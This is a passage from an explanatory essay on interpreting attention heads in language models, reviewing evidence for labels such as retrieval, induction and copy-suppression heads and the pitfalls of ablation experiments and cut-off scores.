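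If there were a clear gap in the scores, small changes in the test would not change the size of the class. With a fixed cut-off of 0.1, Bayram found between 81 and 95 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, depending on the lengths of the test documents. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* reports a related effect for a model that processes both text and speech. Much the same heads stood out whether the random tokens were text, speech or a mixture, but their scores varied. With a fixed cut-off, a head could therefore receive the label on text but not on speech, even if its rank among the other heads barely changed.

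Some researchers select a fixed share of the top-scoring heads instead of using a fixed cut-off score. Wang, Li and colleagues define retrieval heads as the top 5% of heads, which gives Qwen2.5-7B 39 of them out of 784. Bayram, using a cut-off of 0.1 on the shortcut score, counted 59 in the same model. Ranking makes it easier to compare models whose scores run on different scales. But it also guarantees that every model has retrieval heads and that they are rare, so neither is a discovery. Evidence that they are rare has to come from the scores themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues provide some, having found that fewer than one head in ten accounted for half of the total positive score in each of the eight sound-and-video models they examined.

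A cut-off can still be useful. An engineer with enough memory to keep the full text available to only 50 heads needs a list of 50, and a score is a sensible way to choose them, whether or not the fiftieth head belongs to the same natural class as the first. But shared class matters a good deal if someone studies the top few heads and applies the findings to the whole list. Those findings are least likely to hold for the heads just above the cut-off, whose place on the list depends most on the details of the test.

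A high prefix-matching score shows that the head attended to the right tokens when random text repeated, and a high logit contribution shows that it pushed toward the answer, at least along the direct route. Both findings apply to the kind of text tested. They justify putting the head on a shortlist, and they can be strong evidence against a label that predicts something else. They don't show whether the model relies on the head, since another head might do the same thing or a later layer might cancel its output. Testing that requires changing the head and measuring the effect.

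## What interventions show about a head's role

If removing a head makes a model perform worse, the model was relying on that head for something. Whether the result supports the head's label depends on what the label implies. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for matching claims to evidence, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels.

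Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from a layer's activations, they have found an association. They may conclude that the layer contains information about refusal, but something earlier in the model might cause both the activations and the refusals. If changing the activations makes refusals rarer, the researchers have interventional evidence. They may conclude that the change affects refusal on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism for refusal or that the change would work on other prompts. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, for instance that a certain change would have made the model refuse a request it answered. Evidence at one of these three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) does not support a claim at a higher level.

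A head's prefix-matching score is associational evidence about its role. Removing the head and finding that the model continues fewer repeats on average is interventional evidence. The claim that the model wrote "war" in a particular text because head 10.7 suppressed "love" is counterfactual, and no average over many texts can establish it. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 improves the model's predictions on average but makes them worse almost as often as it makes them better. To explain one prediction, an experimenter has to rerun the model on that text without the suppression.

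Joshi and colleagues observe that researchers often report associations in the language of interventions or counterfactuals. Functional labels make this easy, because the phrase "induction head" is the same whichever kind of evidence supports it.

### How head 10.7 suppresses a copy

"Copy suppression" has one of the most detailed defences of any label in the field. The prompt "All's fair in love and" illustrates the three steps that McDougall and colleagues describe. First, early layers predict that "love" will come again, so the residual stream at "and" contains a component along $u_{\text{love}}$, the row of the final matrix that produces the logit for "love". Second, the QK circuit of head 10.7 matches this component to the position where "love" appeared, so the head attends there. Third, the OV circuit writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". Since the probabilities must add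 up to one, "war" becomes more likely.

An induction head searches for earlier occurrences of the current token. Head 10.7 searches for earlier occurrences of the token that the model is about to predict, and the team tested this on the weights. Let $e_b$ be the output of the model's first MLP block for token $b$ alone, which represents the token better in this model than its original embedding does. If the stream at the current position contained only a prediction of token $a$, and an earlier position contained only token $b$, two expressions would describe the head:

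$$u_a^T W_Q^T W_K\, e_b \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_a^T W_O W_V\, e_b$$

Copy suppression depends on two quantities, the attention score from the prediction of token $a$ to an earlier token $b$ and the change in $a$'s logit when the head attends to $b$. When $a$ and $b$ are the same token, the attention score must be especially high and the logit change especially low.

Both requirements hold for most of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, predicting the token gives it a higher attention score than any other token. For 84.7%, the token's logit is among the ten that fall most when the head attends to the token.

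The attention result could also arise if the head matches any token with itself, whether or not the model is predicting it. This is possible because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits. To test this, the team replaced $u_a$ with $e_a$, which represents the token as an input instead of as a prediction. The match became much weaker, as expected if the head performs copy suppression.

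The analysis of the weights covered an idealised case, so the team also examined ordinary web text. In 78% of the cases where the head gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The team then sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. That 5% accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a token from the text, the head attended to that token, and the token's logit was among those that fell most.

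These checks also suggest that "copy suppression" is slightly too narrow a name. The head often suppresses a variant of the attended word more than the word itself, such as "prison" when the text contains "prisons". It hardly suppresses some very common words, including "of" and "that". Neither exception is a serious problem for the label, but predictions based on it about the head's effect on a particular token would sometimes be wrong.

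### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behavior this account covers by removing everything else the head does. From what the head writes in response to each earlier token, they kept only the part that lowers that token's logit. They also kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. In the example, the head could still lower the logit of "love" because "love" appeared earlier, but it could do almost nothing else.

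They compared this reduced head with no head at all. For each version, they measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when the two are identical. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{reduced}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

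where each $\bar{D}$ is an average over web text. If removing the head moved the predictions by 0.100 on average, and reducing it to copy suppression moved them by 0.023, the share would be 77%. The actual result was 76.9%.

The 76.9% figure gives more weight to predictions that the head changes a lot, where the account works best, so it does not mean that the head suppresses copies 76.9% of the time. In the 1% of cases where removing the head had the largest effect, copy suppression explained 88.1% of that effect. The measure also covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, not its effect through later heads, though the direct effect accounts for most of the head's benefit to the model.

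The percentage also depends on how the effect is measured. When the team used the change in loss instead of the KL divergence, copy suppression explained 82% of the head's average effect. In this average, predictions that the reduced head makes too good can offset those it makes too bad. When the team counted only the size of each change, not its direction, the figure fell to 45%.

More importantly, the reduced head keeps its real attention weights on the tokens that pass the 5% filter, so the 76.9% does not test whether the account explains how strongly the head attends to each of them. In a harder test, the team recalculated the attention using only the residual stream's prediction of each token, as the second step of the account implies. This recovered just 25% of the head's effect. The team raised this to 61% by including related words and fitting two parameters for every token in the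 vocabulary. Something else in the stream also influences where the head attends, and they could not identify it.

For comparison, they applied the same reductions to the other heads in the last three layers. No other head scored as high as head 10.7 on the full test, but for many of them either half of the reduction alone preserved more than 50% of the effect. A score of 50% on one half is therefore unimpressive, and head 10.7's 76.9% on both halves is less remarkable than it would be if other heads scored near zero. The evidence is strong that head 10.7 mostly suppresses the tokens it attends to, and that these are usually tokens the model was about to repeat. The account of what determines its attention is much less complete.

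The idea of measuring how much of a model's performance survives came from causal scrubbing, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022. A researcher first states a hypothesis about which differences between texts should matter to each component, then replaces the component's activation with one from another text that should be equivalent under that hypothesis. For instance, if an early head only tells an induction head which token came before, its output at "cart" in "fig cart" should be interchangeable with its output at the token after "fig" in any other text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict just as well after these replacements.

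When experimenters applied causal scrubbing to the induction heads of a small two-layer model, the standard two-head account preserved only 35% of the heads' benefit. A looser hypothesis, which let information reach the induction heads by more routes, preserved 89%. The 35% figure is not directly comparable with the 76.9% for copy suppression, because causal scrubbing tested where the induction heads' attention comes from, whereas the 76.9% test left the attention of head 10.7 in place. The 25% and 61% results are closer equivalents. For both labels, a simple account of where the head attends left out much of what happens on real text.

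### Factual recall or copy suppression

Francesco Ortu and colleagues gave head 10.7 another label, "factual recall head", which they used for heads that favour a true answer when the prompt contains a false one. Each prompt began with the word "Redefine", stated a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then repeated the sentence without its last word. GPT-2 usually copied the falsehood, although the team had chosen only facts that it could state correctly without the falsehood in the prompt. When they strengthened the attention of heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false word, the model gave the true answer far more often. They concluded that these heads support factual answers by suppressing false ones.

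Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced the effect. With normal attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 prompts. It gave 5,032 true answers with five times the attention and 5,274 with ten times. At a hundred times, the number fell to 70 because such a large change disrupted the model. When they strengthened random heads in the same layers by up to ten times, the model still mostly repeated the falsehoods, so the improvement depended on these particular heads.

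This is good interventional evidence that the heads affect the choice between the two answers, but it cannot show why. In every prompt, the word available for copying was also false, so a head that suppresses falsehoods would have the same effect as one that suppresses copies, however many such prompts the experimenters used. Joshi and colleagues compare this sort of problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet distinguishes them. A prompt that states the truth would likewise distinguish the two explanations of these heads.

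| What the heads suppress | Effect of strengthening them after a falsehood | Effect of strengthening them after a truth |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | More true answers | Little change |
| Copied words, true or false | More true answers | Fewer true answers |

When Campregher and colleagues replaced the falsehood in each prompt with the truth, strengthening the heads now reduced the number of true answers. With ten times the attention, GPT-2 gave the right answer less than 70% of the time, even though the prompt had just stated it. Accuracy also fell in Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, whose wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Some of this decline might come from the disruption caused by large changes. But GPT-2's accuracy was already below 90% at five times the attention, a setting that greatly improved its answers after falsehoods. Copy suppression explains both that improvement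 and the decline after true statements, while selective suppression of falsehoods explains only the improvement.

The heads don't seem to recall the facts either. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence already contained the answer, as in a question about who makes the Toyota Corolla. With ten times the attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Suppressing the copied falsehood evidently lets the model give another answer, and in GPT-2 that answer often comes from elsewhere in the prompt. Pythia-6.9B did better without such hints, improving from about 30% to about 40%, so it was probably recalling more of the answers. An engineer who trusted the label might strengthen a "factual recall head" to make a model more truthful, and the model would then do worse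 whenever its input was accurate.

However, "copy suppression" does not fully describe the group. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that some heads had a large effect for certain kinds of answer and almost none for others. Head 24.5 favoured the true answer when the answer was a language and the false one when it was a place. These effects nearly cancelled over the full set of prompts, so the head would have seemed irrelevant from the average alone.

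### Heads that score high on two tests

Removing heads can also mislead researchers when the heads that fit one label tend to fit another as well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, examines this problem in the debate over how models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. It compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task. If a prompt gives "hot, cold" and "tall, short" as examples, a function-vector head's output might represent something like "give the opposite".

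The test for function-vector heads is an intervention. The experimenters record a head's average output on prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so the examples no longer show the task, and insert the recorded average. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt.

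The study covered 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In each model, the experimenters listed the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and shared only 5% to 15% in the other five. In most models, though, the typical function-vector head ranked between the 90th and 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score. An experimenter who removes more than the top few induction heads will therefore also remove many that carry function vectors.

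Yin and Steinhardt first found that removing induction heads harmed learning from examples more than removing random heads did, as earlier studies had. They then repeated the experiment but left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The harm in the first experiment had apparently come mostly from heads that scored high as both induction heads and function-vector heads.

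The control tests only induction heads that are not also strong function-vector heads, so it cannot show which of a shared head's two abilities matters. A shared head could need its induction behaviour to produce the function vector. The scoring also favours function-vector heads, because it selects them by their effect on few-shot answers but selects induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and evaluation, so the result isn't circular, but one would still expect the function-vector score to be better at finding heads that matter for few-shot answers.

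*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* also attributes part of the conflict with Olsson's team to their use of different measures. Olsson's team compared the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which shows how much a longer context helps. Yin and Steinhardt counted correct answers after ten examples of a task. When measured by the loss difference, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning can therefore be roughly right for the loss difference but wrong for accuracy after ten examples.

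The two kinds of head are also connected during training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then declined. The experimenters found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model develop the function-vector mechanism.

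Their alternative explanation is that these heads kept doing induction but took on additional work, which spread their attention more widely and lowered their induction scores. They think this fits less well with the harm done by removing function-vector heads that have little induction behaviour. Suppressing induction heads during training could test the first explanation by showing whether function-vector heads still develop.

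*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of induction heads. Token-level heads copy one token at a time and are vital for copying nonsense, where there is nothing to copy but the exact tokens. Concept-level heads copy whole words and attend to the ends of words made of several tokens. They are responsible for tasks that depend on meaning, such as translating a word.

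The most informative result came when Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, and models began to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The models kept the meaning and lost the exact wording, as one would expect if a separate route for meaning were still working. A general loss of ability would have produced errors of many kinds. Similar evidence from studies of H. M. led neuroscientists to split memory into several kinds. The result with the heads is a good reason to replace the broad label "induction head" with two narrower ones, at least for anyone interested in what the heads copy. The team also argues that the concept-level heads may matter more widely for in-context learning.

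### When other heads compensate

In all these experiments, later components may make up for part of what the experimenter removes, an effect called self-repair. McDougall and colleagues measured it in the "Mary and John" task by removing the Name Mover Heads and recording how much each later head's contribution to the right answer changed. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the compensation.

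Copy suppression produces this effect without dedicated backup. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary", and the suppression heads, responding to that prediction, subtract 1. When the experimenter removes the name movers, the logit loses the 3, but it also regains the 1 because the suppression heads no longer have a prediction to suppress. The logit falls by only 2, so the experimenter underestimates the name movers' contribution.

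Other heads do act as backups. They normally contribute little, because they attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. Once the name movers are gone, these heads attend to the name and copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the prediction of the name in the residual stream, the obvious candidate, is the signal that controls the backups. Removing that prediction from the name movers' output changed most of the backup heads very little. Since nobody knows what triggers the backups, it is hard to predict how much they will compensate in a new experiment.

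The suppression heads compensate for each other as well. Removing head 10.7 leaves predictions that head 11.10 can suppress. Experimenters can address this by removing both heads, or by measuring what a head adds to the logits in a run with no heads removed.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can also affect the result, since zeros may disturb later layers in ways that averages mostly avoid. Yin and Steinhardt used averages in their main experiments, then tried zeros and the output of another randomly chosen head. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads, so their main conclusion is unlikely to result from the choice of replacement.

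### What to compare the damage with

Removing almost any group of heads does some damage, so experimenters usually remove random heads as a comparison. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) takes the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, because some layers affect the output more than others. Xu identified three heads in Pythia 1B with a strong induction pattern. The test used random text in which a pair of tokens appears once and its first token then appears again. The intact model completed the pair only 4.05% of the time. Removing the three heads reduced this to 0.25%, while removing three random heads from the same layers gave 4.40%.

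The comparison was less clear in OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Removing four induction heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but removing four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.30%. Those layers contained many other heads with some induction behaviour, so the random set was probably not a neutral control.

Removing heads can have a clearly different effect from removing random ones without showing what role they play. Xu also removed eight heads in Pythia 1B that attend mainly to the previous token. None of them was among the three induction heads, yet accuracy on the same task fell to zero. This makes sense if they supply the information that the induction heads search for. But the accuracy figures alone would justify calling these eight "induction heads" as much as the other three. The attention patterns and an account of how the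 heads work together justify the different names.

A single random set can also be very unrepresentative. In another test on Pythia 1B, Xu removed a random set of heads and found that accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. When Xu removed eight other random sets, accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu tested several possible reasons for the large rise, including the effect of particular heads in the set, but none explained it. Xu recommends using at least five random sets whenever the effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

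In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) did find the cause of a similar problem. They wanted to use a model's retrieval heads as a compact memory for long documents, and chose 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they attend to the answer when given the question. Disabling these heads reduced the model's score on long-document questions from 82.5 to 54.4. They also disabled 23 random sets of 16 heads, matched by layer, which gave scores from 52.6 to 85.5, with a median of 79.3. Most of the random sets did less damage than the chosen heads, but three did at least as much.

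The five most harmful random sets were the five that contained either head 8.9 or head 8.11. Disabling 8.9 alone lowered the model's score by 16.9 points, and disabling 8.11 alone lowered it by about 10, though the second estimate is less certain. Disabling any one of six other heads from the random sets lowered the score by less than one point. When the team re-enabled the critical head in each of the five sets, the model scored between 69.0 and 86.1, always better than it did without its retrieval heads.

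With only one random set, the team would have had about a one in five chance of including a critical head, and might have concluded that the retrieval heads mattered no more than others. The team found the problem by using many sets and explained it by testing heads one at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the chosen heads reduced the score from 71.5 to 44.1, and none of the 23 random sets reduced it as much.

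Heads 8.9 and 8.11 were not among the 16 that Ma and colleagues selected as retrieval heads. The model clearly needs at least head 8.9 to answer questions about long documents. That head might find relevant text in a way the attention test doesn't detect, or it might supply something that many other heads use for many purposes. Either would produce the same drop in score.

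## Whether a head keeps its role when the input changes

An intervention shows what a head does only on the texts the experimenter chose. On other texts, the head often seems to do something different, which could have more than one explanation.

Suppose a head attends from a surname to the first name before it in news stories, and from a closing bracket to its opening bracket in computer code. It may have two unrelated roles that training happened to put in the same head, or one general role, linking the second half of a pair to the first. If the head instead links names in one paragraph but does nothing in the next, where another head links them, the role passes between heads.

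Testing the head on a new kind of input helps to show whether it has one general role or two separate ones. If the head completes pairs, it should also attend from a closing quotation mark to the opening one. There is no reason to expect this if it has two unrelated roles. Intervening inside the head would give stronger evidence. If an experimenter can disable the part of the QK circuit that matches brackets without changing how the head handles names, the roles are separate.

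To show that a role passes between heads, the experimenter has to keep the task the same while changing the text. Removing different heads should then hurt performance on different texts. A drop in a head's score is weaker evidence, since it can score just below a cut-off and still contribute.

### Several roles in one head

Head 1.4 in a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks is an early example of a head with several roles. Researchers noticed that it acted as an induction head in one part of a prompt and attended to the last few tokens in another. They collected about five million of its attention patterns from 5,000 samples of web text and code and found further behaviours, such as attending from the indentation of a line of code to an earlier, deeper indentation.

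The researchers then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours. At the token where each behaviour mattered, they forced the head to attend only to the start of the text. The accuracy of the model's top prediction fell from 93% to 25% on prompts that called for continuing a repeat, from 100% to 4% on the indentation prompts, and from 100% to 80% on prompts that relied on the last few tokens. Doing the same at other tokens made little difference. The model therefore relied on the head for all three behaviours, but the researchers could not work out how the head produced them, so a common mechanism remained possible.

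In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a similar head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Earlier work had studied this head because it helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the model splits into those two parts. It also attends between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

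A head may treat tokens the same way even when they look different to a reader. To check for this, the team recorded the head's queries, keys and outputs, and plotted the main directions in which each varied. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The team regards such clusters only as a hint, because a large difference in a plot may have no effect on where the head attends. They propose, but have not yet run, a more direct test: building three heads that each perform one behaviour and checking that together they reproduce the original.

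Estimates of how many heads have several roles depend heavily on how researchers count roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) puts the share in GPT-2 Small at 90% or more, but this relies on the researchers' judgement of which roles are unrelated. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) instead sorted attention into twelve fixed operations, such as attending to the previous token or continuing a repeat. Oskin recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B at 102,400 positions in four novels, and excluded attention to "sinks", the tokens that heads attend to when they have nothing to contribute. In a typical head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of the remaining attention. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

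However, several of Oskin's operations are just distances, such as 17 to 64 tokens back. A head that always found the subject of a verb would seem diffuse by this measure, because subjects can be near or far. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure. So the same attention can look like one role or many, depending on how finely the researcher divides it.

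### A neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

A component can also seem to change its role when the evidence never showed that it had one. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. It used the common method of collecting the sentences that activate a neuron most and looking for what they share.

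In questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, it responded to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Any one of these datasets alone would have suggested a clear label. Across four datasets, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

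This may not mean that the neurons have several roles, because the team found patterns about as often in random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions (82% of the time, against 80% for neurons). In random sets of sentences, they found patterns only 14% of the time. The explanation seems to be that BERT places similar sentences near one another and that each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, but the kind of sentence differs between datasets.

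Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which a direction tracks in all text, from dataset-level concepts, which it tracks only in text similar to a particular dataset. A dataset-level label can be accurate for Quora questions, but researchers who study only those questions can't tell whether the concept is global or dataset-level. The same problem arises for heads when researchers look only at the examples with the strongest attention. The comparison with random directions suggests that, before concluding that a head has one or more roles, researchers should check how often the same procedure finds a role in something arbitrary.

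### One role in several settings

Luger and colleagues also studied a head that earlier work had found selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, none of the examples where the head's attention was strongest were multiple-choice questions. They included a dialogue between two speakers and a passage where the model had to classify a sentiment. The same plots that had separated the line-width head's behaviours showed a single cloud of points for this head, which suggests that its roles are related.

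The team found a possible general role for the head in its weights. In the residual stream, the model's direction for "correct answer" and its directions for different sorts of relevant content are nearly at right angles to one another. The head's key weights, which prepare earlier tokens for matching, map these directions close together, so the head responds similarly to the right answer to a question and the relevant part of a dialogue. When the team applied the same analysis to the line-width head's behaviour with years, they found only other directions about years.

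The team's best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, which is to find and copy the content the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. This is a weakness, since a description as loose as "finds relevant content" would fit many heads.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) had better evidence for a general role, because they predicted what an intervention would do. They compared the "Mary and John" task with one that lists objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same for both tasks. Most of the heads that copied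 the name in one task copied the colour in the other, so "Name Mover Head" is too narrow a label for most of these heads, at least in GPT-2 Medium.

In the name task, three "inhibition heads" reduce the mover heads' attention to the name that occurs twice. These heads did not help in the colour task, and disrupting them slightly improved the result. Merullo and colleagues found that they were still active there, but their signal covered all the colours at once and so didn't lead the mover heads to favour any of them. When the team adjusted four heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads responded as expected from the name task. The inhibition heads thus seem to keep the same role in both tasks, although in the colour task they don't receive the information they need to perform it usefully.

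The team chose these two tasks because they expected them to require similar steps. They note that the circuit for another task, deciding which number is greater, shares almost nothing with the one for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) mentions this study and others on reuse, and advises against assuming either success or failure in a new setting.

Some attention heads in translation models may also have general roles. The right German translation of "it" depends on the gender of the noun that "it" stands for, which may be several sentences back. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, forced single heads to put 99% of their attention on a chosen word, and measured whether the model then ranked the right translation highest. They tested four models translating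 from English into four languages. In one model, two heads in layer 18 improved accuracy across different word pairs, languages and grammatical problems. The team calls such heads "general-purpose".

The experimenters forced the attention, which bypassed the QK circuit, so this result covers only what each head writes once its attention is directed to the right word. A head that copies whatever it attends to would help in all of these settings, even if it never found the right word by itself. Maka and colleagues also found heads that attend to the relevant word but whose attention hardly matters. For two such heads, they tried attention weights from 1% to 99% and saw no significant change in accuracy, perhaps because other heads attend to the same words.

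It can be hard to tell whether a head has one general role or two related ones. Feucht and colleagues separated heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words, but some heads fit both descriptions. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7B, for example, ranks third for copying tokens but also attends to the ends of multi-token words. The researchers suggest that such heads may simply copy the next "thing", whatever its size. If so, the division into token-level and concept-level heads is right for most copying heads but splits a single role in two for these.

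### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

The best-known argument that a role passes between heads is about retrieval. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a random string of letters and digits in a long text and asked five models to recall it. They applied the copy-and-paste criterion of Wu's team to each token separately, counting a head as active at a step if it attended most to the token being copied.

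In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at some step, but only about 13 were active at a typical one. The team compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that score highest on average. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set. If 10 heads are active and 6 of them are on the list, the two sets contain 24 distinct heads, so the overlap is 6/24, or 0.25. The average overlap was 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across the five models.

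These figures sound low, but the measure penalises any difference in size between the sets. With 13 active heads and a list of 20, the overlap could not exceed 13/20, or 0.65, even if every active head were on the list. Lin and colleagues also tried longer lists and found that the overlap fell further. They concluded that the active heads mostly lie outside even a broader fixed list. Simple arithmetic suggests the opposite. A list of 100 heads makes the combined set at least 100 heads large, so an average overlap of 0.124 means that at least 12.4 active heads per step were on the list. The same calculation gives a minimum for each length of list in Llama-3.1-8B:

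| Heads on the fixed list | Average overlap | Highest possible average | Active heads on the list, out of about 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | At least 7.0 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.26 | At least 10.5 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.13 | At least 12.4 |

Nearly all the active heads at a typical step therefore come from the same 100. More than half of the 238 heads are outside that list, but together they account for less than one active head per step. The active retrieval heads change from step to step, but mostly within a stable group of about a tenth of the model's heads.

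Scoring one token at a time probably explains much of the remaining change. A head that gives the right token 40% of its attention and some other token 41% scores zero, although it may contribute almost as much as it did a step earlier. If each head in a fixed group of 26 met the criterion at random half the time, an average of 13 would be active at each step. Across two neighbouring steps, about 19.5 heads would be active at least once and 6.5 would be active both times, an overlap of about 0.33. The observed overlap between neighbouring steps in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.28, so most of this turnover could arise without any role passing from one head to another.

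Some of the change seems to depend on the text. Wu and colleagues had reported that 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B were active for every hidden sentence they tried, while weaker heads responded only to certain parts of a sentence, such as "eating a sandwich" but not "in Dolores Park". Their cut-off of 0.1 was low enough to include these weaker heads in the class.

Lin and colleagues also tested the effect of disabling heads. At each step, they ran the model once to find the active heads, then disabled those heads and ran the step again. The model almost never recalled the string. Disabling a similar number of heads from the top of the fixed list impaired recall far less. This is good evidence that the fixed list leaves out heads that matter for particular tokens. But the comparison favours the active heads, because the experimenters chose them separately for each token,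 after seeing which heads had attended to the token the model was about to produce. Disabling all 100 heads on the longer list would show whether the model can recall the string using only the heads outside it. A graded score, such as how much each head adds to the correct token's logit, would show whether the heads that seem to drop out stop contributing.

The team found signs that heads replace one another when some are missing. When the team disabled at least the five most important active heads, an average of 4.5 to 7 other heads from the fixed list became active at a step where they had been inactive. These replacements did not prevent accuracy from falling from 100% to zero by the time the team had disabled 20 heads.

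They also tested whether following the heads step by step is useful. They gave a model only the parts of a document that five chosen heads attended to, and asked questions that required combining several facts. With Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the heads afresh at each step scored 0.56, against 0.51 for a fixed set. With Llama-3.2-3B the fixed set did better, and in the other three models the difference was at most 0.02. If the role moved between heads as much as the overlap figures suggest, one would expect a larger advantage.

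Other studies that average over many tokens find stable sets. Oskin picked the 16 heads in Mistral-7B whose copying best predicted the next word in half of the four novels, then repeated the selection on the other half, and 13 were the same. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the ranking of retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B stays much the same from one language to another. The heads that help turn a retrieved idea into a particular language are largely a different group, with only two of the top 15 in common for English, German and Swahili. "Retrieval head" thus seems to describe a fairly stable group of heads that retrieve on average, but it is a poor guide to which of them will retrieve for a given token.

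### Heads that reverse their effect

A head that does the opposite of its labelled role is a bigger problem for the label than a head that sometimes does nothing. Researchers studying conflicts between a prompt and what a model learned in training have divided heads into "context heads", which favour the prompt, and "memory heads", which favour what the model learned. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this division in Gemma, an open model from Google, in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*.

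In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the capitals of countries after giving it a false answer. The prompt stated the false answer either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph that supported it with invented evidence. The researchers set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how much the probability of the false answer changed. They ranked the heads by this change in the single-sentence version and called the top four "context heads".

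Two of the four heads had the opposite effect when the falsehood came in a paragraph. Removing head 9.3 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 in the single-sentence version and lowered it by 0.17 in the paragraph version. For head 13.5, the change went from +0.11 to −0.13. The other two heads' effects kept the same sign but became smaller.

The name "context head" is confusing here. If removing a head makes the prompt's answer more likely, the head was suppressing that answer, so one would expect it to be called a memory head. Li and colleagues seem to have named the heads after the effect of removing them. The reversal does not depend on the name, and an engineer who removed head 9.3 to make the model follow its prompts would get the opposite result when the prompt was a well-written paragraph.

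The reversal of the effect does not show that the head's own role reversed. Suppose head 9.3 passes the country's name to the end of the question. After a single false sentence, this might help later layers recall the true capital. After a paragraph that repeatedly connects the country with a false capital, it might help them find the false one. The head would have the same role in both cases, and its effect on the answer would depend on what the later layers did with its output. The changes in probability are not enough to test this, but one could compare where the head attends and what it writes in the two versions.

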